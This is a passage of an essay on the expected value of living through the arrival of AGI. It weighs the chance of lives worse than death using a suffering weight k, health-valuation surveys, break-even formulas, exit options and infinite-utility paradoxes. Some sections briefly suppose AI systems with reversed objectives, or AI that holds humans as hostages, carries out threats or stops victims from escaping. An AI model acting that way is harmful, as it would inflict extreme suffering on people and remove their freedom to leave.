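Newspapers reported this result, from a survey of 2,778 researchers, as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. But the survey offered human extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome. A researcher who feared that people would survive in misery would have chosen the same category. Other questions in the survey, about outcomes as bad as extinction, don't separate death from suffering either. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents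 gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance.

One person's risk could be higher than the 5%. If AGI made life wonderful for 99% of people and unbearable for the rest, many researchers would call the result good on balance, but the other 1% would be worse off than if they had died. It would be more useful to ask researchers how many people alive today will have lives worse than death after AGI.

### Are such outcomes very unlikely?

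One argument that surviving is very unlikely to be worse than dying is that almost nobody wants suffering for its own sake. Far more people work to make the future good than to make it terrible. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a civilisation able to settle space would probably be able to make its inhabitants' lives worth living.

Sotala and Gloor argue that people often fail to use technology for good. When they wrote, about 795 million people were going hungry while a third of all food was wasted. Better ships made it possible to carry close to 12 million Africans across the Atlantic into slavery. The Center for Reducing Suffering gives factory farming as another precedent. In each case, the people who benefited had power over the victims and little reason to care about them. People might be in the same position as those victims after losing control to AI or its owners.

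These precedents also support a more hopeful reading. Sotala and Gloor discuss West's argument that people are generally "not evil, just lazy": they tolerate cruelty when it is the easiest way to get what they want. If meat grown from cells becomes cheaper than farmed meat, factory farms could disappear without any improvement in human character. Machines have already reduced the demand for forced labour. Since AGI would do nearly all useful work better than people, its owners would gain very little by exploiting them. This is a strong reason to expect that few living people would be victims of incidental suffering, but it does not apply to revenge, sadism or threats, where the suffering is intended.

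A related argument is that very few of the goals a badly designed AI might have would lead it to keep humans alive and in pain. Most would lead it to kill them for their resources or to ignore them. This is convincing for goals chosen at random, but developers aim for AI that cares about people, which makes both near misses and reversed objectives more likely than they would be by chance. The experiments with narrow training also raise the possibility of an AI that imitates human villains.

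Carl Shulman, as summarised by Sotala and Gloor, has offered another reason for optimism. Future civilisations might use some of their resources to create as much pleasure or as much suffering as possible. If the two are equally easy to produce, even a weak preference for pleasure would create more pleasure than suffering overall, though any particular person could still suffer.

Sotala and Gloor also give reasons to think undirected change would tend to make life worse. Many things have to go right for a life to go well, and one serious failure can ruin it. Psychologists have found that bad events usually affect people more strongly than good ones, and that people recover only partly from disability or the death of a spouse. But people in slums report being more satisfied than outsiders expect, often because of family and religion, though they may still feel a great deal of pain. These findings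 make a disappointing future more plausible, but a life of extreme suffering needs a more specific cause.

The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that even if each scenario is very unlikely, the chance that at least one of them happens may not be negligible. That combined chance depends on how likely each scenario is, and a long list of scenarios is not evidence that any of them is likely. Ten independent scenarios with a 0.5% chance each give an almost 5% chance that at least one happens, whereas ten with a one-in-a-million chance each give only about one in 100,000.

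Uncertainty about the arguments sets a more important limit. Suppose someone concludes that their personal risk is one in a million, but sees a 1% chance that their reasoning is badly wrong and the true risk is 1%. Their overall estimate should be about one in 10,000, a hundred times higher. To defend a much lower figure, they would have to be almost certain about the motives of future rulers and the behaviour of machines that nobody has built. Carelessly chosen 1% figures can also exaggerate a risk, so this reasoning supports caution about extremely low estimates rather than any particular number.

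## How much happiness would make up for extreme suffering?

On the German health scale described earlier, about eight months of perfect health make up for a year in the worst state of illness. A year of torture would presumably take much more. The suffering weight, k, is the number of years of the good outcome needed to make up for one year of the bad outcome. It is 0.661 for the worst German state compared with perfect health, and it would be 10 if one terrible year took ten good years to make up for.

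Suppose someone who survives AGI has a 99% chance of a thousand good years and a 1% chance of a thousand terrible ones. If each good year is worth 1 and each terrible year is worth -k, the good life adds 990 to the expected value. The terrible life subtracts 100 if k is 10, and 10,000 if k is 1,000. With these odds and lengths, whether surviving has positive expected value depends on k.

k may be large because the bad feelings are more intense than the good ones, or because suffering matters more than happiness of the same intensity. If torture is 50 times as intense as the pleasure of an ordinary good year, and suffering also counts double, k is 100. The distinction matters because AGI could lower k by making pleasure more intense, but it could not change how much suffering matters.

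### When equal intensities cancel

Classical utilitarians give happiness and suffering the same weight, so an hour of pain cancels out an hour of equally intense pleasure. They can still hold that it takes many hours of happiness to make up for one hour of extreme suffering, because the worst human pains seem far more intense than the best human pleasures.

Carl Shulman attributed this imbalance to evolution in *Are Pain and Pleasure Equally Energy-Efficient?* (2012). A deadly injury deprives an animal of all its future offspring, while mating once adds only a few at most, so natural selection favored extreme pain more strongly than extreme pleasure. Designed minds need not have the same imbalance. By default, Shulman expects that hardware built for pleasure would produce as much pleasure per joule as hardware built for pain would produce pain.

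Knutsson (2017) objects that nobody has explained what these units are. He compares the claim to asking whether fear or pride takes more energy to produce, which has no answer until someone defines a unit of each. He adds that Shulman's claim is about amounts, not intensity, since a machine could produce a huge amount of pleasure as many mild moments. By contrast, *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains* argues that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of a single dimension. If so, it makes sense to compare their intensities, even though nobody can yet measure them.

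If happiness and suffering are symmetric, so that equal intensities cancel, then it is worth accepting seventy years of the worst possible torture to get 71 years of equally intense bliss afterwards. Many people would refuse even if the bliss lasted until the stars burned out.

A defender of symmetry can reply that nobody has felt pleasure as intense as torture, so people who refuse the trade are probably imagining something much weaker. Magnus Vinding responds to this in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*. He argues that most people have never felt anything close to the worst possible pain either, so they may be underestimating both sides. He also cites people who have experienced unusually intense bliss, some through meditation, and still reject symmetry. Inexperience is a good reason to be unsure about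 k, but not a reason to favour any particular value.

### Giving suffering extra weight

A more moderate view is that suffering matters more than equally intense happiness, but only by a finite factor. If the factor is 10, ten minutes of pleasure make up for one minute of equally intense pain.

Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), argues that it is hard to say what it means to give suffering more weight than happiness. Weighting suffering by a factor of 10 requires units that measure both. If the units measure moral importance, a unit of suffering is by definition as important as a unit of happiness, and the extra weight disappears. If they measure how much an experience adds to or takes away from a person's well-being, the extra weight can favor choices that leave that person worse off. Ord imagines that everyone wants to accept 5 units of suffering to gain 10 units of happiness.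 Someone who triples the weight of suffering would count this as a loss of 5 and forbid it, although everyone would be better off.

His argument is disputed. Knutsson (2016) complains that the essay makes strong claims without pointing readers to published work that challenges them, and the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord’s “Why I’m Not a Negative Utilitarian”* also calls the essay's account of negative utilitarianism misleading. But the point about units matters for V, which measures only one person's well-being. The quality weight of a terrible year should already include everything that makes the year bad for that person, so multiplying it by an extra factor would count some of the harm twice.

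An extra weight does make sense if the units measure only how strong a feeling is. Knutsson mentions one such unit, the smallest difference in pleasure or pain that a person can notice. A pain a hundred of these steps below neutral might harm someone more than a pleasure a hundred steps above neutral benefits them. This claim is about what is good for the person, so it belongs in k.

### Suffering that nothing can offset

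The strictest form of the third view is that no amount of happiness can make up for any suffering. Ord tests this by imagining a paradise where someone pricks their thumb on a rose thorn and finds that the smell of the rose more than makes up for it. On the strict view, it would be better to reduce everyone in paradise to a life of muzak and potatoes than to allow the pinprick.

Denying that pleasure has any value of its own leads to a similar conclusion. Lukas Gloor's *Tranquilism* (2017) proposes that an experience is as good as it can be when the person has no craving for it to change. Vinding also finds it plausible that no experience is better than being completely undisturbed. If so, no year could be better than neutral, as on the minimalist theories of welfare mentioned earlier. k would then be undefined, because there would be no positive quality to compare the suffering with.

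Most people who think some suffering cannot be offset believe this only of suffering above a threshold. Tomasik's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* (2015) gives the example of "necklacing" in 1980s South Africa, in which attackers put a petrol-filled tyre around a victim and set it on fire. The victim could take 20 minutes to die. Tomasik accepts that a mind could feel pleasure as intense as this pain, but he does not think any amount of it would make up for the pain.

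Ord replies with a long sequence of pains, from agony down to a pinprick, in which each is barely distinguishable from the next. Suppose each pain is at most twice as bad as the one below it. If the sequence has 100 steps, the agony is at most 2¹⁰⁰ times as bad as the pinprick, which is enormous but finite. A happy year can make up for a pinprick, so enough happiness could make up for the agony, unless there is a limit to how much value happiness can have.

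Someone who believes in a threshold could accept that limit. Under the exponential curve discussed earlier, a life is never worth more than 250 good years, however long it is, so nothing within one life could offset a period of suffering with a value of −300. But the suffering would still be only finitely bad, so a small enough chance of it could be worth taking.

Tomasik instead suggests placing the threshold at the point where the sufferer would give up every future reward to make the pain stop. This gives a reason to draw a sharp line between two similar pains, because a person would press a "stop" button during one and not during the other. But he notes that someone in extreme pleasure might accept endless suffering to make the pleasure continue. If we don't trust that person's judgement, it is unclear why we should trust that of the person in pain.

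The novelist Fanny Burney had a breast removed without anaesthetic in 1811. The operation took 20 minutes, and she wrote to her sister that she screamed throughout the cutting but never tried to stop the surgeons. By Tomasik's test, even this pain was below the threshold. She lived for another 28 years, more than 700,000 times as long as the operation, so the operation could have been worthwhile even if k were in the hundreds of thousands.

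Other defenders of a threshold say that the happiness needed to make up for a pain rises without limit as the pain approaches the threshold. If the threshold is a pain of 100 on some scale, a pain of strength s might require s/(100 − s) happy years. This gives 1 year for a pain of 50, 99 years for a pain of 99, and 9,999 years for a pain of 99.99. The jump to infinity is then less sudden, but a pain of 99.99 would still require about a hundred times as much happiness as a pain of 99, even though the two would feel almost the same.

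Tiny risks are a more serious problem for threshold views. Suppose one happy life could make up for a one-in-a-trillion chance of agony. By the usual rules for weighing risks, a trillion happy lives could then make up for certain agony. So if no amount of happiness can make up for the agony, none can make up for any chance of it either. A commenter on *Infinite dust specks are worse than one torture* asks whether anyone would prefer ten years of annoying pain to a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of a tenth of a second of excruciating pain. *Against Lexical Suffering Focused Utilitarianism* warns that such views also invite a kind of mugging. For example, a stranger could get all your money by threatening to cause extreme suffering, even if you were almost certain that the threat was empty.

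Ordinary life also carries some risk of agony, from burns, accidents and certain illnesses. A strict threshold would therefore count against living through next week as well as living to see AGI, and no amount of safety research could reduce the risk enough to change that. Someone who thinks next week is worth living has to either ignore very small chances or treat extreme suffering as finitely bad, perhaps with a very large k.

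### One life or many

Many objections to offsetting suffering with happiness concern trades between people. The philosopher John Rawls argued that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons. As *Utilitarianism and the pandemic* explains, utilitarians can let small benefits to many people outweigh one large benefit to someone else. *Compassionate Principlism* describes the moral asymmetry Jamie Mayerfeld defends, in which relieving suffering matters more morally than increasing happiness, and some people's happiness cannot compensate for the suffering of others.

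A recent debate about torture and specks of dust raises the same issue. *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that enough tiny discomforts, spread across enough people, are worse than torturing one person. One reader replied that suffering exists only within a conscious individual, so nobody feels the total. That reply would not apply if one person felt all the specks over a very long life.

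In a single life, the person who suffers can also be the one who benefits. Someone who would never torture a stranger to make a thousand other people happy can, without inconsistency, accept a painful operation to live longer. Ord's example of 5 units of suffering for 10 of happiness is also strongest when the same person gets both, because forbidding the trade overrules the only person it affects.

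Unlike a patient who suffers through an operation and benefits later, a person who survives AGI and ends up in the worst outcome may never get the good years. They had only the chance of a better life in return for their suffering. People accept similar gambles whenever they drive, since a crash could leave them with terrible burns. If they understand the odds and choose for themselves, nobody else has suffered for their benefit.

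Tomasik doubts that even later happiness in the same life really makes up for suffering. He considers creating one person who alternates between an hour of torture and two hours of bliss. He suspects that more people would agree to this than to creating one tortured person and two blissful ones, but he sees little difference, because during each hour of torture the person would still rather not exist. His worry is stronger for very long lives, because if someone has almost nothing in common with the self who will suffer 900 years from now, the trade becomes more like one between two people.

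### How much happiness do people ask for?

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked 474 Americans to imagine a world of extreme happiness, similar to falling in love, and extreme unhappiness, similar to torture. One group said what percentage of people would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. The other group imagined that everyone experienced both feelings, and said what percentage of the time people would have to be happy. The average answers were 76% of people and 75% of the time, or about three times as much happiness as unhappiness.

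Participants therefore treated trades within a life almost exactly like trades between people, although philosophers usually think the difference matters. Caviola and colleagues point out that people may have thought torture is more intense than falling in love, so a ratio of three to one does not show that they gave suffering extra weight.

To deal with this, the researchers gave another 356 people a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable, with mild feelings at −1 and +1. Participants still wanted 72% of people to be happy when both feelings were extreme, and 65% when both were mild. This fits the idea that suffering counts for more as it becomes more intense, though the difference lost statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

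When the happiness was mild (+1) and the suffering was extreme (−100), respondents wanted 82% of people to be happy, but even someone who weighed both equally should have wanted more than 99%. When the happiness was extreme and the suffering mild, respondents wanted 62%, although just over 1% would have been enough with equal weighting. They understood that intensity mattered but hardly adjusted for it, so their answers are weak evidence for any exact value of k.

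People ask for far more happiness when they have to cause the suffering themselves. Caviola and colleagues describe a pilot study in which Rozin and Royzman asked 14 people whether they would press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of equally intense pleasure. All refused, and none would press it for less than 800 minutes of pleasure. When the researchers instead offered a minute of pleasure to each of many people, all but one participant said no number would be enough. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* reports another pilot, in which Caviola's team asked 172 people how many happy people a new world would need for every unhappy one before they would press a button to create it. The average answer was about 100.

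These studies partly measure reluctance to harm others. A survey by Tomasik, which the Center also reports, is more relevant to a person's own prospects. Tomasik asked 99 people whether they would accept a minute of extreme suffering to add happy years to their own lives, and about 45% said no number of years would be enough. Refusing this trade for 50 happy years implies a k above 26 million. Yet many people risk extreme suffering for much smaller rewards when they choose risky sports or put off medical care, so the survey answers may reflect horror at the question more than how respondents would weigh a real choice.

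### Why health surveys give such small numbers

The standard questionnaire in health economics, the EQ-5D, describes a person's health by mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Researchers then ask members of the public how many years in full health they would accept in place of a longer life in a given state. They need a different question for states worse than death, because nobody can live a negative number of years.

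In *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States*, people who judged a health state worse than death chose between dying immediately and living for ten years, partly in that state and then in full health. If someone thought a year in the state followed by nine healthy years was as good as dying immediately, the state scored −9. The shortest time in the state was three months, so the lowest possible score was −39, and k could be as high as 39. But the researchers then followed the usual practice of compressing negative scores, which turned −9 into −0.9 and left no score below −0.975.

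*Introducing the composite time trade-off* describes a newer method, in which people imagine ten years of full health followed by ten years in the bad state, and decide how many of the healthy years they would give up to avoid the bad ones. They have only ten healthy years to give up, so no state can score below −1. We can therefore learn little from a published weight of −0.661 about how bad people think the worst states are.

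| Evidence | What people weighed | Value of k |
|---|---|---|
| German health scale | Perfect health against the worst illness described | 0.66 |
| *Canadian Valuation of EQ-5D Health States*, before compression | Years in full health against years in a bad state | Up to 39 |
| Caviola and colleagues | Extreme happiness against extreme suffering | About 3 |
| Caviola's pilot study | Happy people against unhappy people in a new world | About 100 |
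| Rozin and Royzman | One person's pleasure against another's pain | At least 800 |
| Tomasik's survey | Happy years against a minute of extreme suffering | No limit for about 45% of people |

People also disagree more than averages show. In *Acute and chronic impact of cardiovascular events on health state utilities*, 31 of 200 participants rated an acute stroke worse than death, while 84% rated it better. No more than 5.5% rated any of the five other heart and circulation conditions worse than death. In the hospital survey by Emily Rubin and colleagues (2016) mentioned earlier, about two-thirds of the 180 patients considered incontinence no better than death.

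People who live with a condition often judge it less harshly than healthy people do. Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues (2011) surveyed people with locked-in syndrome, who are fully conscious but almost completely paralysed. Of the 65 whose answers they could use, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy. Many they contacted did not reply, and those who did may have been happier than the rest. Still, the result suggests that healthy people can be badly wrong about which lives are worse than death.

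### When a bearable state lasts too long

A state of health may be worth enduring for a few months but not for years. Health economists call the longest time someone would choose to spend in it the maximal endurable time. In *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states*, Peasgood, Carlton and colleagues (2026) looked for this limit in interviews with 21 Australian adults. For example, they asked people whether they would prefer six months or a year in very poor health, and then whether they would prefer those six months or immediate death.

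Almost half of the participants preferred the state to immediate death but preferred a shorter time in it to a longer one. Their tipping points ranged from three months to two years. Some may have wanted the first weeks mainly to say goodbye and put their affairs in order, which would make those weeks valuable even if the state itself was bad from the start. The sample is too small to show how common such preferences are.

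If these preferences are right, multiplying years by a fixed quality weight can badly underestimate the harm of a long bad life. Suppose the first year in a state is worth 0.2 to someone and each later year is worth −0.3. Asked about a single year, they would rate the state better than death, but a thousand years in it would be worth about −300. Nobody has asked people about centuries in such a state, and *Time trade-off* notes that when someone judges a state worse than death, the judgement applies only to the length of time the researchers asked about.

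### How people forget duration

Memory makes long suffering even harder to judge. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues (1993), 32 people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same, then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly but stayed unpleasant. When they had to repeat one of the trials, 22 chose the longer one, although it contained all the pain of the shorter trial and more.

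Kahneman called this duration neglect. People seem to judge a past experience mainly by its worst moment and its end, so a less painful ending can improve the memory even if it adds to the total pain. Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found a similar pattern in 154 patients who had a colonoscopy. The procedures lasted 4 to 69 minutes, but their length had almost no relation to how much total pain the patients remembered.

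The same happens when people judge whole lives. Ed Diener, Derrick Wirtz and Shigehiro Oishi (2001) asked people how desirable various invented lives were. Participants rated a terrible life as better if it continued for several more years that were bad but less terrible, and a wonderful life as worse if it continued for several more years that were only mildly pleasant.

If each moment matters to the person living it, duration neglect leads people to underestimate both long suffering and long happiness. A person who survived a century of torture and then enjoyed a peaceful year might remember the torture as less bad than it was. Anyone choosing between lives should therefore not rely only on how they would look in hindsight. Some philosophers would reply that the shape of a life matters in its own right, but even a good ending would not remove the years of pain.

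### Beyond the limits of the human body

People can imagine states worse than the worst one on a health questionnaire. In *A new method for valuing health*, researchers asked people who preferred ten years in the questionnaire's worst state to immediate death whether any health problem would be bad enough to change their minds. Torture is worse than most illnesses, and advanced medicine could keep victims alive and conscious through it and prevent the adaptation that seems to help people with locked-in syndrome. Patients can usually hope that their pain will ease or end, but someone kept alive by a permanent regime might not. Values of k from studies of illness could therefore be far too low for deliberate torture.

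They could also be too high if AGI makes much greater happiness possible. Suppose a year of engineered torment has a quality of −300 and a very good year for an ordinary human mind has a quality of 3. Then k is 100. If the good outcome also includes engineered bliss with a quality of 300 a year, k falls to 1. But torment may become more extreme without happiness increasing as much, because a torturer would want to make pain as intense as possible, while people in a good world might choose to keep minds much like their own.

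Each kind of bad outcome needs its own value of k. For a life that is only slightly bad, k could be well below 1. For severe illness or neglect, the uncompressed health scores support values up to about 40. For engineered torture, hundreds or thousands seem more plausible, though no study has come close to measuring it. Someone estimating their own prospects could try several values across that range and work out how likely each kind of bad life would have to be to outweigh the good ones.

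## When does the expected value turn negative?

A person who reaches AGI and survives it may have a good life or a life worse than death. If a good year is worth 1 and a bad year is worth −k, the value they can expect is:

p₁L₁ − k × p₂L₂

Here p₁ and L₁ are the probability and length of the good life, and p₂ and L₂ are those of the bad one. The chance of reaching AGI multiplies both terms, so it cannot change the sign of the expected value.

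The total is negative when k × p₂L₂ is larger than p₁L₁. Dividing both sides by p₁ and by kL₂ gives the break-even condition:

p₂/p₁ > L₁/(kL₂)

The left side is the odds of the bad life against the good one. If the two lives are equally long and k is 10, the expected value turns negative once the bad life is more than a tenth as likely as the good one.

The table gives the break-even odds for three values of k. For someone with a 50% chance of a good life, the percentage in brackets is the chance of a bad life at which the expected value is zero.

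| k | Bad life as long as the good one | Bad life ten times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 1 (50%) | 1 to 10 (5%) |
| 10 | 1 to 10 (5%) | 1 to 100 (0.5%) |
| 100 | 1 to 100 (0.5%) | 1 to 1,000 (0.05%) |

The invented probabilities used earlier gave one person a risk of about 0.11% from s-risks. A good life, at 50%, is about 450 times as likely. If the good and bad lives are equally long, the expected value is negative only if k is above 450. That is far higher than health surveys support for severe illness, but not obviously too high for deliberate torture. If the bad life lasts ten times as long, the expected value is negative if k is above 45.

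For someone who discounts future years at 3%, the two columns of the table would be almost the same, because the extra years of the longer bad life would count for very little.

David Althaus applies the same logic to humanity's whole future in *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization*. He compares the ratio of good to bad that someone expects with how much more weight they give to the bad. Someone who expects a thousand times as much good as bad, and thinks reducing the bad is a hundred times as important, should be glad that the future will happen. Likewise, the expected value of a single life is negative if the expected good years divided by the expected bad years is less than k.

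Althaus also illustrates why each bad outcome needs its own k. His example is Anna, who would want many years of flourishing in return for a minute of torture, but would accept a week of depression for an hour of flourishing. Someone might face a 5% chance of a slightly bad life (k = 0.1), a 0.5% chance of severe neglect (k = 10) and a 0.01% chance of torture (k = 1,000), each lasting as long as the good life. Multiplying each probability by its k gives 0.005, 0.05 and 0.1, so this person needs at least a 15.5% chance of the good life to break even. Torture accounts for almost two-thirds of that, although it is by far the least likely of the three bad outcomes.

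### Dying and living longer

The probability of death does not appear in the break-even condition, because death adds nothing to the total. Suppose one person has a 60% chance of 1,000 good years, a 1% chance of 1,000 bad years and a 39% chance of dying. With a k of 100, their total is 600 − 1,000 = −400. Someone much more pessimistic about survival puts the three chances at 6%, 0.1% and 93.9%, which gives a total of 60 − 100 = −40. A higher chance of death brings the total closer to zero, but the sign depends on the odds of the good life against the bad one, which both people put at 60 to 1.

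This holds only if the extra deaths reduce the chances of the good and bad lives by the same proportion. Preventing deaths can change the ratio between those chances. Suppose the first person's chance of dying fell by ten percentage points. If all ten were added to the chance of the good life, the expected value would rise from −400 to −300. If nine were added to the good life and one to the bad life, it would fall to −1,310. Partial success at making AI care about people could therefore worsen a survivor's prospects, which is the worry behind Tomasik's argument about near misses.

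Lengthening the good and bad lives by the same factor doesn't change the sign either. If medicine made all of the first person's possible lives a thousand times longer, the expected value would go from −400 to −400,000. Longer lives would improve this person's prospect only if the good lives were lengthened by a larger factor than the bad ones.

### Why averages mislead

Multiplying the estimated average length of a post-AGI life by its estimated average quality can give an expected value with the wrong sign. In an invented example, this happens when a person has a 90% chance of living 1,000 years at a quality of +1 and a 10% chance of living 100,000 years at −1.

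| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100,000 | 10,900 years |
| Average quality | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) | 0.8 |
| Product of the averages | 10,900 × 0.8 | +8,720 |
| True expected value | 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 100,000 | −9,100 |

The average quality of 0.8 ignores how long each possible life is, but 10,000 of the 10,900 expected years are in the bad life. Weighted by years, the average quality is about −0.83, and multiplying that by 10,900 gives the correct total.

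Multiplying average length by average quality can also make a good prospect look bad. With a 10% chance of 100,000 good years and a 90% chance of 1,000 bad ones, the product is −8,720, while the true expected value is +9,100. The two figures match only when length and quality are uncorrelated.

The length and quality of people's lives may well be correlated after AGI, though the direction is unclear. A society that treats people well might also protect them better from accidents and war, which would make good lives longer. But people in a good world may also shorten their lives by taking risks, refusing some treatments or choosing to die after many centuries. Captors who want to keep someone alive would prevent this, so bad lives could be longer.

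### The freedom to leave

Exit is a person's effective freedom to end or leave a life that has become bad. It can shorten a bad life without shortening a good one, so it can turn the expected value from negative to positive even when the probabilities stay the same.

The person with a 60% chance of 1,000 good years and a 1% chance of 1,000 bad ones had a total of −400 at a k of 100. If they could leave the bad life after one year, it would subtract 1 instead of 1,000, and the total would be +599. The total stays positive if they can leave before 600 years have passed or, with a k of 10,000, before six have.

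Leaving could also mean moving to a place where life was good. If the person could do this after a year, they would also gain 999 good years in that outcome, and the total would rise to about +609. Moving is also safer than dying, because people in a bad period often can't tell how long it will last. Someone who ended their life during a bad decade that would have been followed by 900 good years would lose far more than they avoided.

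Most of the routes to extreme suffering would also remove exit:

- Rulers who want revenge, or who enjoy cruelty, need their victims to stay alive and within reach.
- An AI that carries out a threat by hurting hostages has a reason to stop them from escaping.
- An AI with a reversed objective would treat escape as a failure.
- An AI that values human life but not relief from pain would prevent deaths without asking whether the person wanted to live.
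- Whoever controls the computers on which uploaded minds run could restore a copy that had been allowed to stop.

People are more likely to remain free to leave a lonely or boring world with indifferent rulers, since nobody there gains by making them stay. But whether they leave also depends on what they are able to want. One of Bostrom's readers imagined rulers who modify people's minds to make them behave like the house-elves in Harry Potter, who are devoted to serving their masters. People altered this way might be free to leave but never think of it.

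Exit can be available in most bad lives and still prevent little of the expected harm, because the worst lives are the hardest to leave. Suppose the 1% chance of a bad life is made up of a 0.9% chance of severe neglect (k = 10), which people can leave after a year, and a 0.1% chance of torture (k = 1,000), which they cannot leave. Over 1,000 years without exit, the neglect would subtract 90 from the expected value and the torture 1,000. Exit is available in nine out of ten bad lives but removes only about 8% of the expected harm, and the total expected value is still about −400.

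### Gooen's estimate for a selfish person

In *Critique My Model: The EV of AGI to Selfish Individuals* (2018), Ozzie Gooen estimated how many QALYs a completely selfish person could expect if a single AGI came to control the world. He did not compare the result with a world without AGI. He made the estimate in Guesstimate, a tool he had created for calculating with ranges instead of single numbers.

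The model's mean estimate was 420 QALYs, with a 90% confidence interval from about −300 to 1,600. The interval shows uncertainty about the expected value, not the range of lives a person might have. Gooen said in the comments that the model gave a person about a 99.7% chance of dying, a 0.25% chance of living on indefinitely in a good way and a 0.16% chance of doing so in a bad way.

With those chances, a bad life is about 0.64 times as likely as a good one. If the two are equally long, the total turns negative once k is above about 1.6. The mean is therefore positive only if bad years are not much more intense than good ones. Gooen wrote that he expected bad outcomes to be less likely and less intense than good ones, but that if he was wrong, it might be "quite risky to be alive today". Research on extreme suffering suggests values of k that are nearly all above 1.6.

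One critic questioned these chances, expecting that anyone who lived for a long time after AGI went badly would be unhappy, because most environments that can keep humans alive are not designed to make them happy. Gooen agreed that this would be true of a random environment. But he thought an AI would be much more likely to keep people alive for the sake of their happiness than for any other purpose, since people would have few other uses in the long run. This is a fair reply about indifferent AI, but it doesn't cover an AI that keeps people as hostages or punishes them.

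Another critic objected that Gooen had been completely certain that a selfish person should discount the future. Gooen had used hyperbolic discounting, in which the rate starts high and falls over time, and this had made the total modest when he had expected it to be gigantic. He accepted the criticism and gave a 1% chance to a discount rate of 10⁻¹³ or lower, which raised the mean from 420 QALYs to 100 million.

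Gooen found it alarming that such a small change could matter so much, and later added a note that the comments had made his model "somewhat outdated". The change multiplied the mean by about 240,000 but left it positive, as expected, since it lengthens good and bad lives alike. Uncertainty about discounting made the size of his estimate almost meaningless, but the sign still depended on the odds and on k.

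### Lives with no upper limit

If there is no limit to how long a person might live, their life expectancy can be infinite. The standard example of an infinite expected value is the St Petersburg game, in which the prize doubles each time a coin lands tails and the player collects it at the first heads. A lifespan could follow the same pattern, with a 1/2 chance of 2 years, a 1/4 chance of 4 years, a 1/8 chance of 8 years and so on without end. Each possibility adds one year to life expectancy, so life expectancy is infinite, although the person has a 7/8 chance of living for eight years or less.

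If bad lives follow the same pattern, the total is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. Adding one good term for every bad term gives zero, adding two good terms for every bad one makes the total grow forever, and doing the reverse makes it fall forever, although all three methods eventually use every term. Changing k does not help, because multiplying an infinite loss by 100 leaves it infinite.

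Bostrom, who leaves such questions out of his model, notes that people's expected remaining lifespan may otherwise be infinite both with and without AGI.

Expected value calculations can fail to identify the better option even when a life could be infinitely good but not infinitely bad. *Surreal Decisions* (2021) describes two coin flips that both give infinite utility on heads. On tails, the first gives 10,000 units and the second takes away 10,000. The first is obviously better, but under simple infinite arithmetic both have the same infinite expected value. By the same arithmetic, a 1% chance of an endless good life is worth as much as a 99% chance.

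Peter de Blanc showed that the problem extends far beyond these examples. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), he considered someone who gives some probability to every hypothesis that a computer program could express, and less to those that need more complex programs. A short program can describe an enormous number, so the value at stake can grow faster than the probabilities shrink. De Blanc proved that under these conditions a computable measure of value has a finite expectation only if it has both an upper and a lower limit. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), he extended the work to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly, and found that expected utility is undefined if there is no limit to how good or how bad computable outcomes can be.

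Physics might set a limit on lifespan, and *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) argues that we don't need to cap the value of a quantity that is already limited. But people would have to know the limit. Gooen first assumed that the universe would last for six billion years, then found an estimate that useful computation could continue for 10²⁵⁰⁰ years. A one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of living that long would add 10¹⁵⁰⁰ expected years.

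Tiny probabilities of extremely long lives can dominate the total, even when it is finite. A commenter on *How much should we value life?* pointed out that a physically plausible lifespan of 100 trillion years could justify almost any precaution against dying before AGI. Improbable bad lives have just as much influence. Suppose someone expects 600 quality-adjusted years from ordinary outcomes, then adds a one-in-a-trillion chance of a good life lasting 10¹⁸ years and a two-in-a-trillion chance of an equally long bad one. Even with a k of 1, their total falls to about −1 million. Swapping the two probabilities would make it about +1 million.

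### Limiting how much a life can be worth

One response is to put a limit on value. The mathematician Karl Menger argued that only an upper limit on utility could solve the St Petersburg paradox. Diminishing returns are not enough by themselves. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* shows that even if each doubling of a life's length adds only the same amount of value, prizes can grow fast enough to make the expectation infinite again.

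*Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* summarises another argument for a limit, from the economist Robert Aumann. If value had no limit, then for any chance of winning, however small, some prize would justify giving up a long and happy life for a gamble in which losing meant death. The paper replies that this does not rule out infinite value, because a long and happy life could itself have infinite value, with nothing better. A dying patient should then accept any operation that offered a chance of such a life, however slim. That may be right for someone with weeks to live, but a healthy person would also have to accept any gamble that even slightly raised their chance of living to see ageing cured.

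If the value of good lives has a limit, the value of bad ones needs one too, or the expected value could still be minus infinity. *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019) states a theorem that any utility function meeting the conditions of expected utility theory must have both limits. But choosing them brings back the disagreement about k. If no life can be worth more than 250 or less than −250, a 60% chance of the best life and a 1% chance of the worst have an expected value of +147.5. If the lower limit is −25,000 instead, the expected value is −100.

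*A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (2021) mentions that neurons can fire only so fast, so the brain's sense of value must reach a limit. This could limit how good or bad a moment feels, but not how many such moments a life contains. The paper also reports the philosopher Robert Martin's objection that any limit is subjective and would differ between people and circumstances.

A lower limit also implies that further suffering hardly counts for someone already close to it. If a life is at −24,999 and cannot fall below −25,000, another million years of torture would count as less bad than losing one good year, and the person being tortured would surely disagree.

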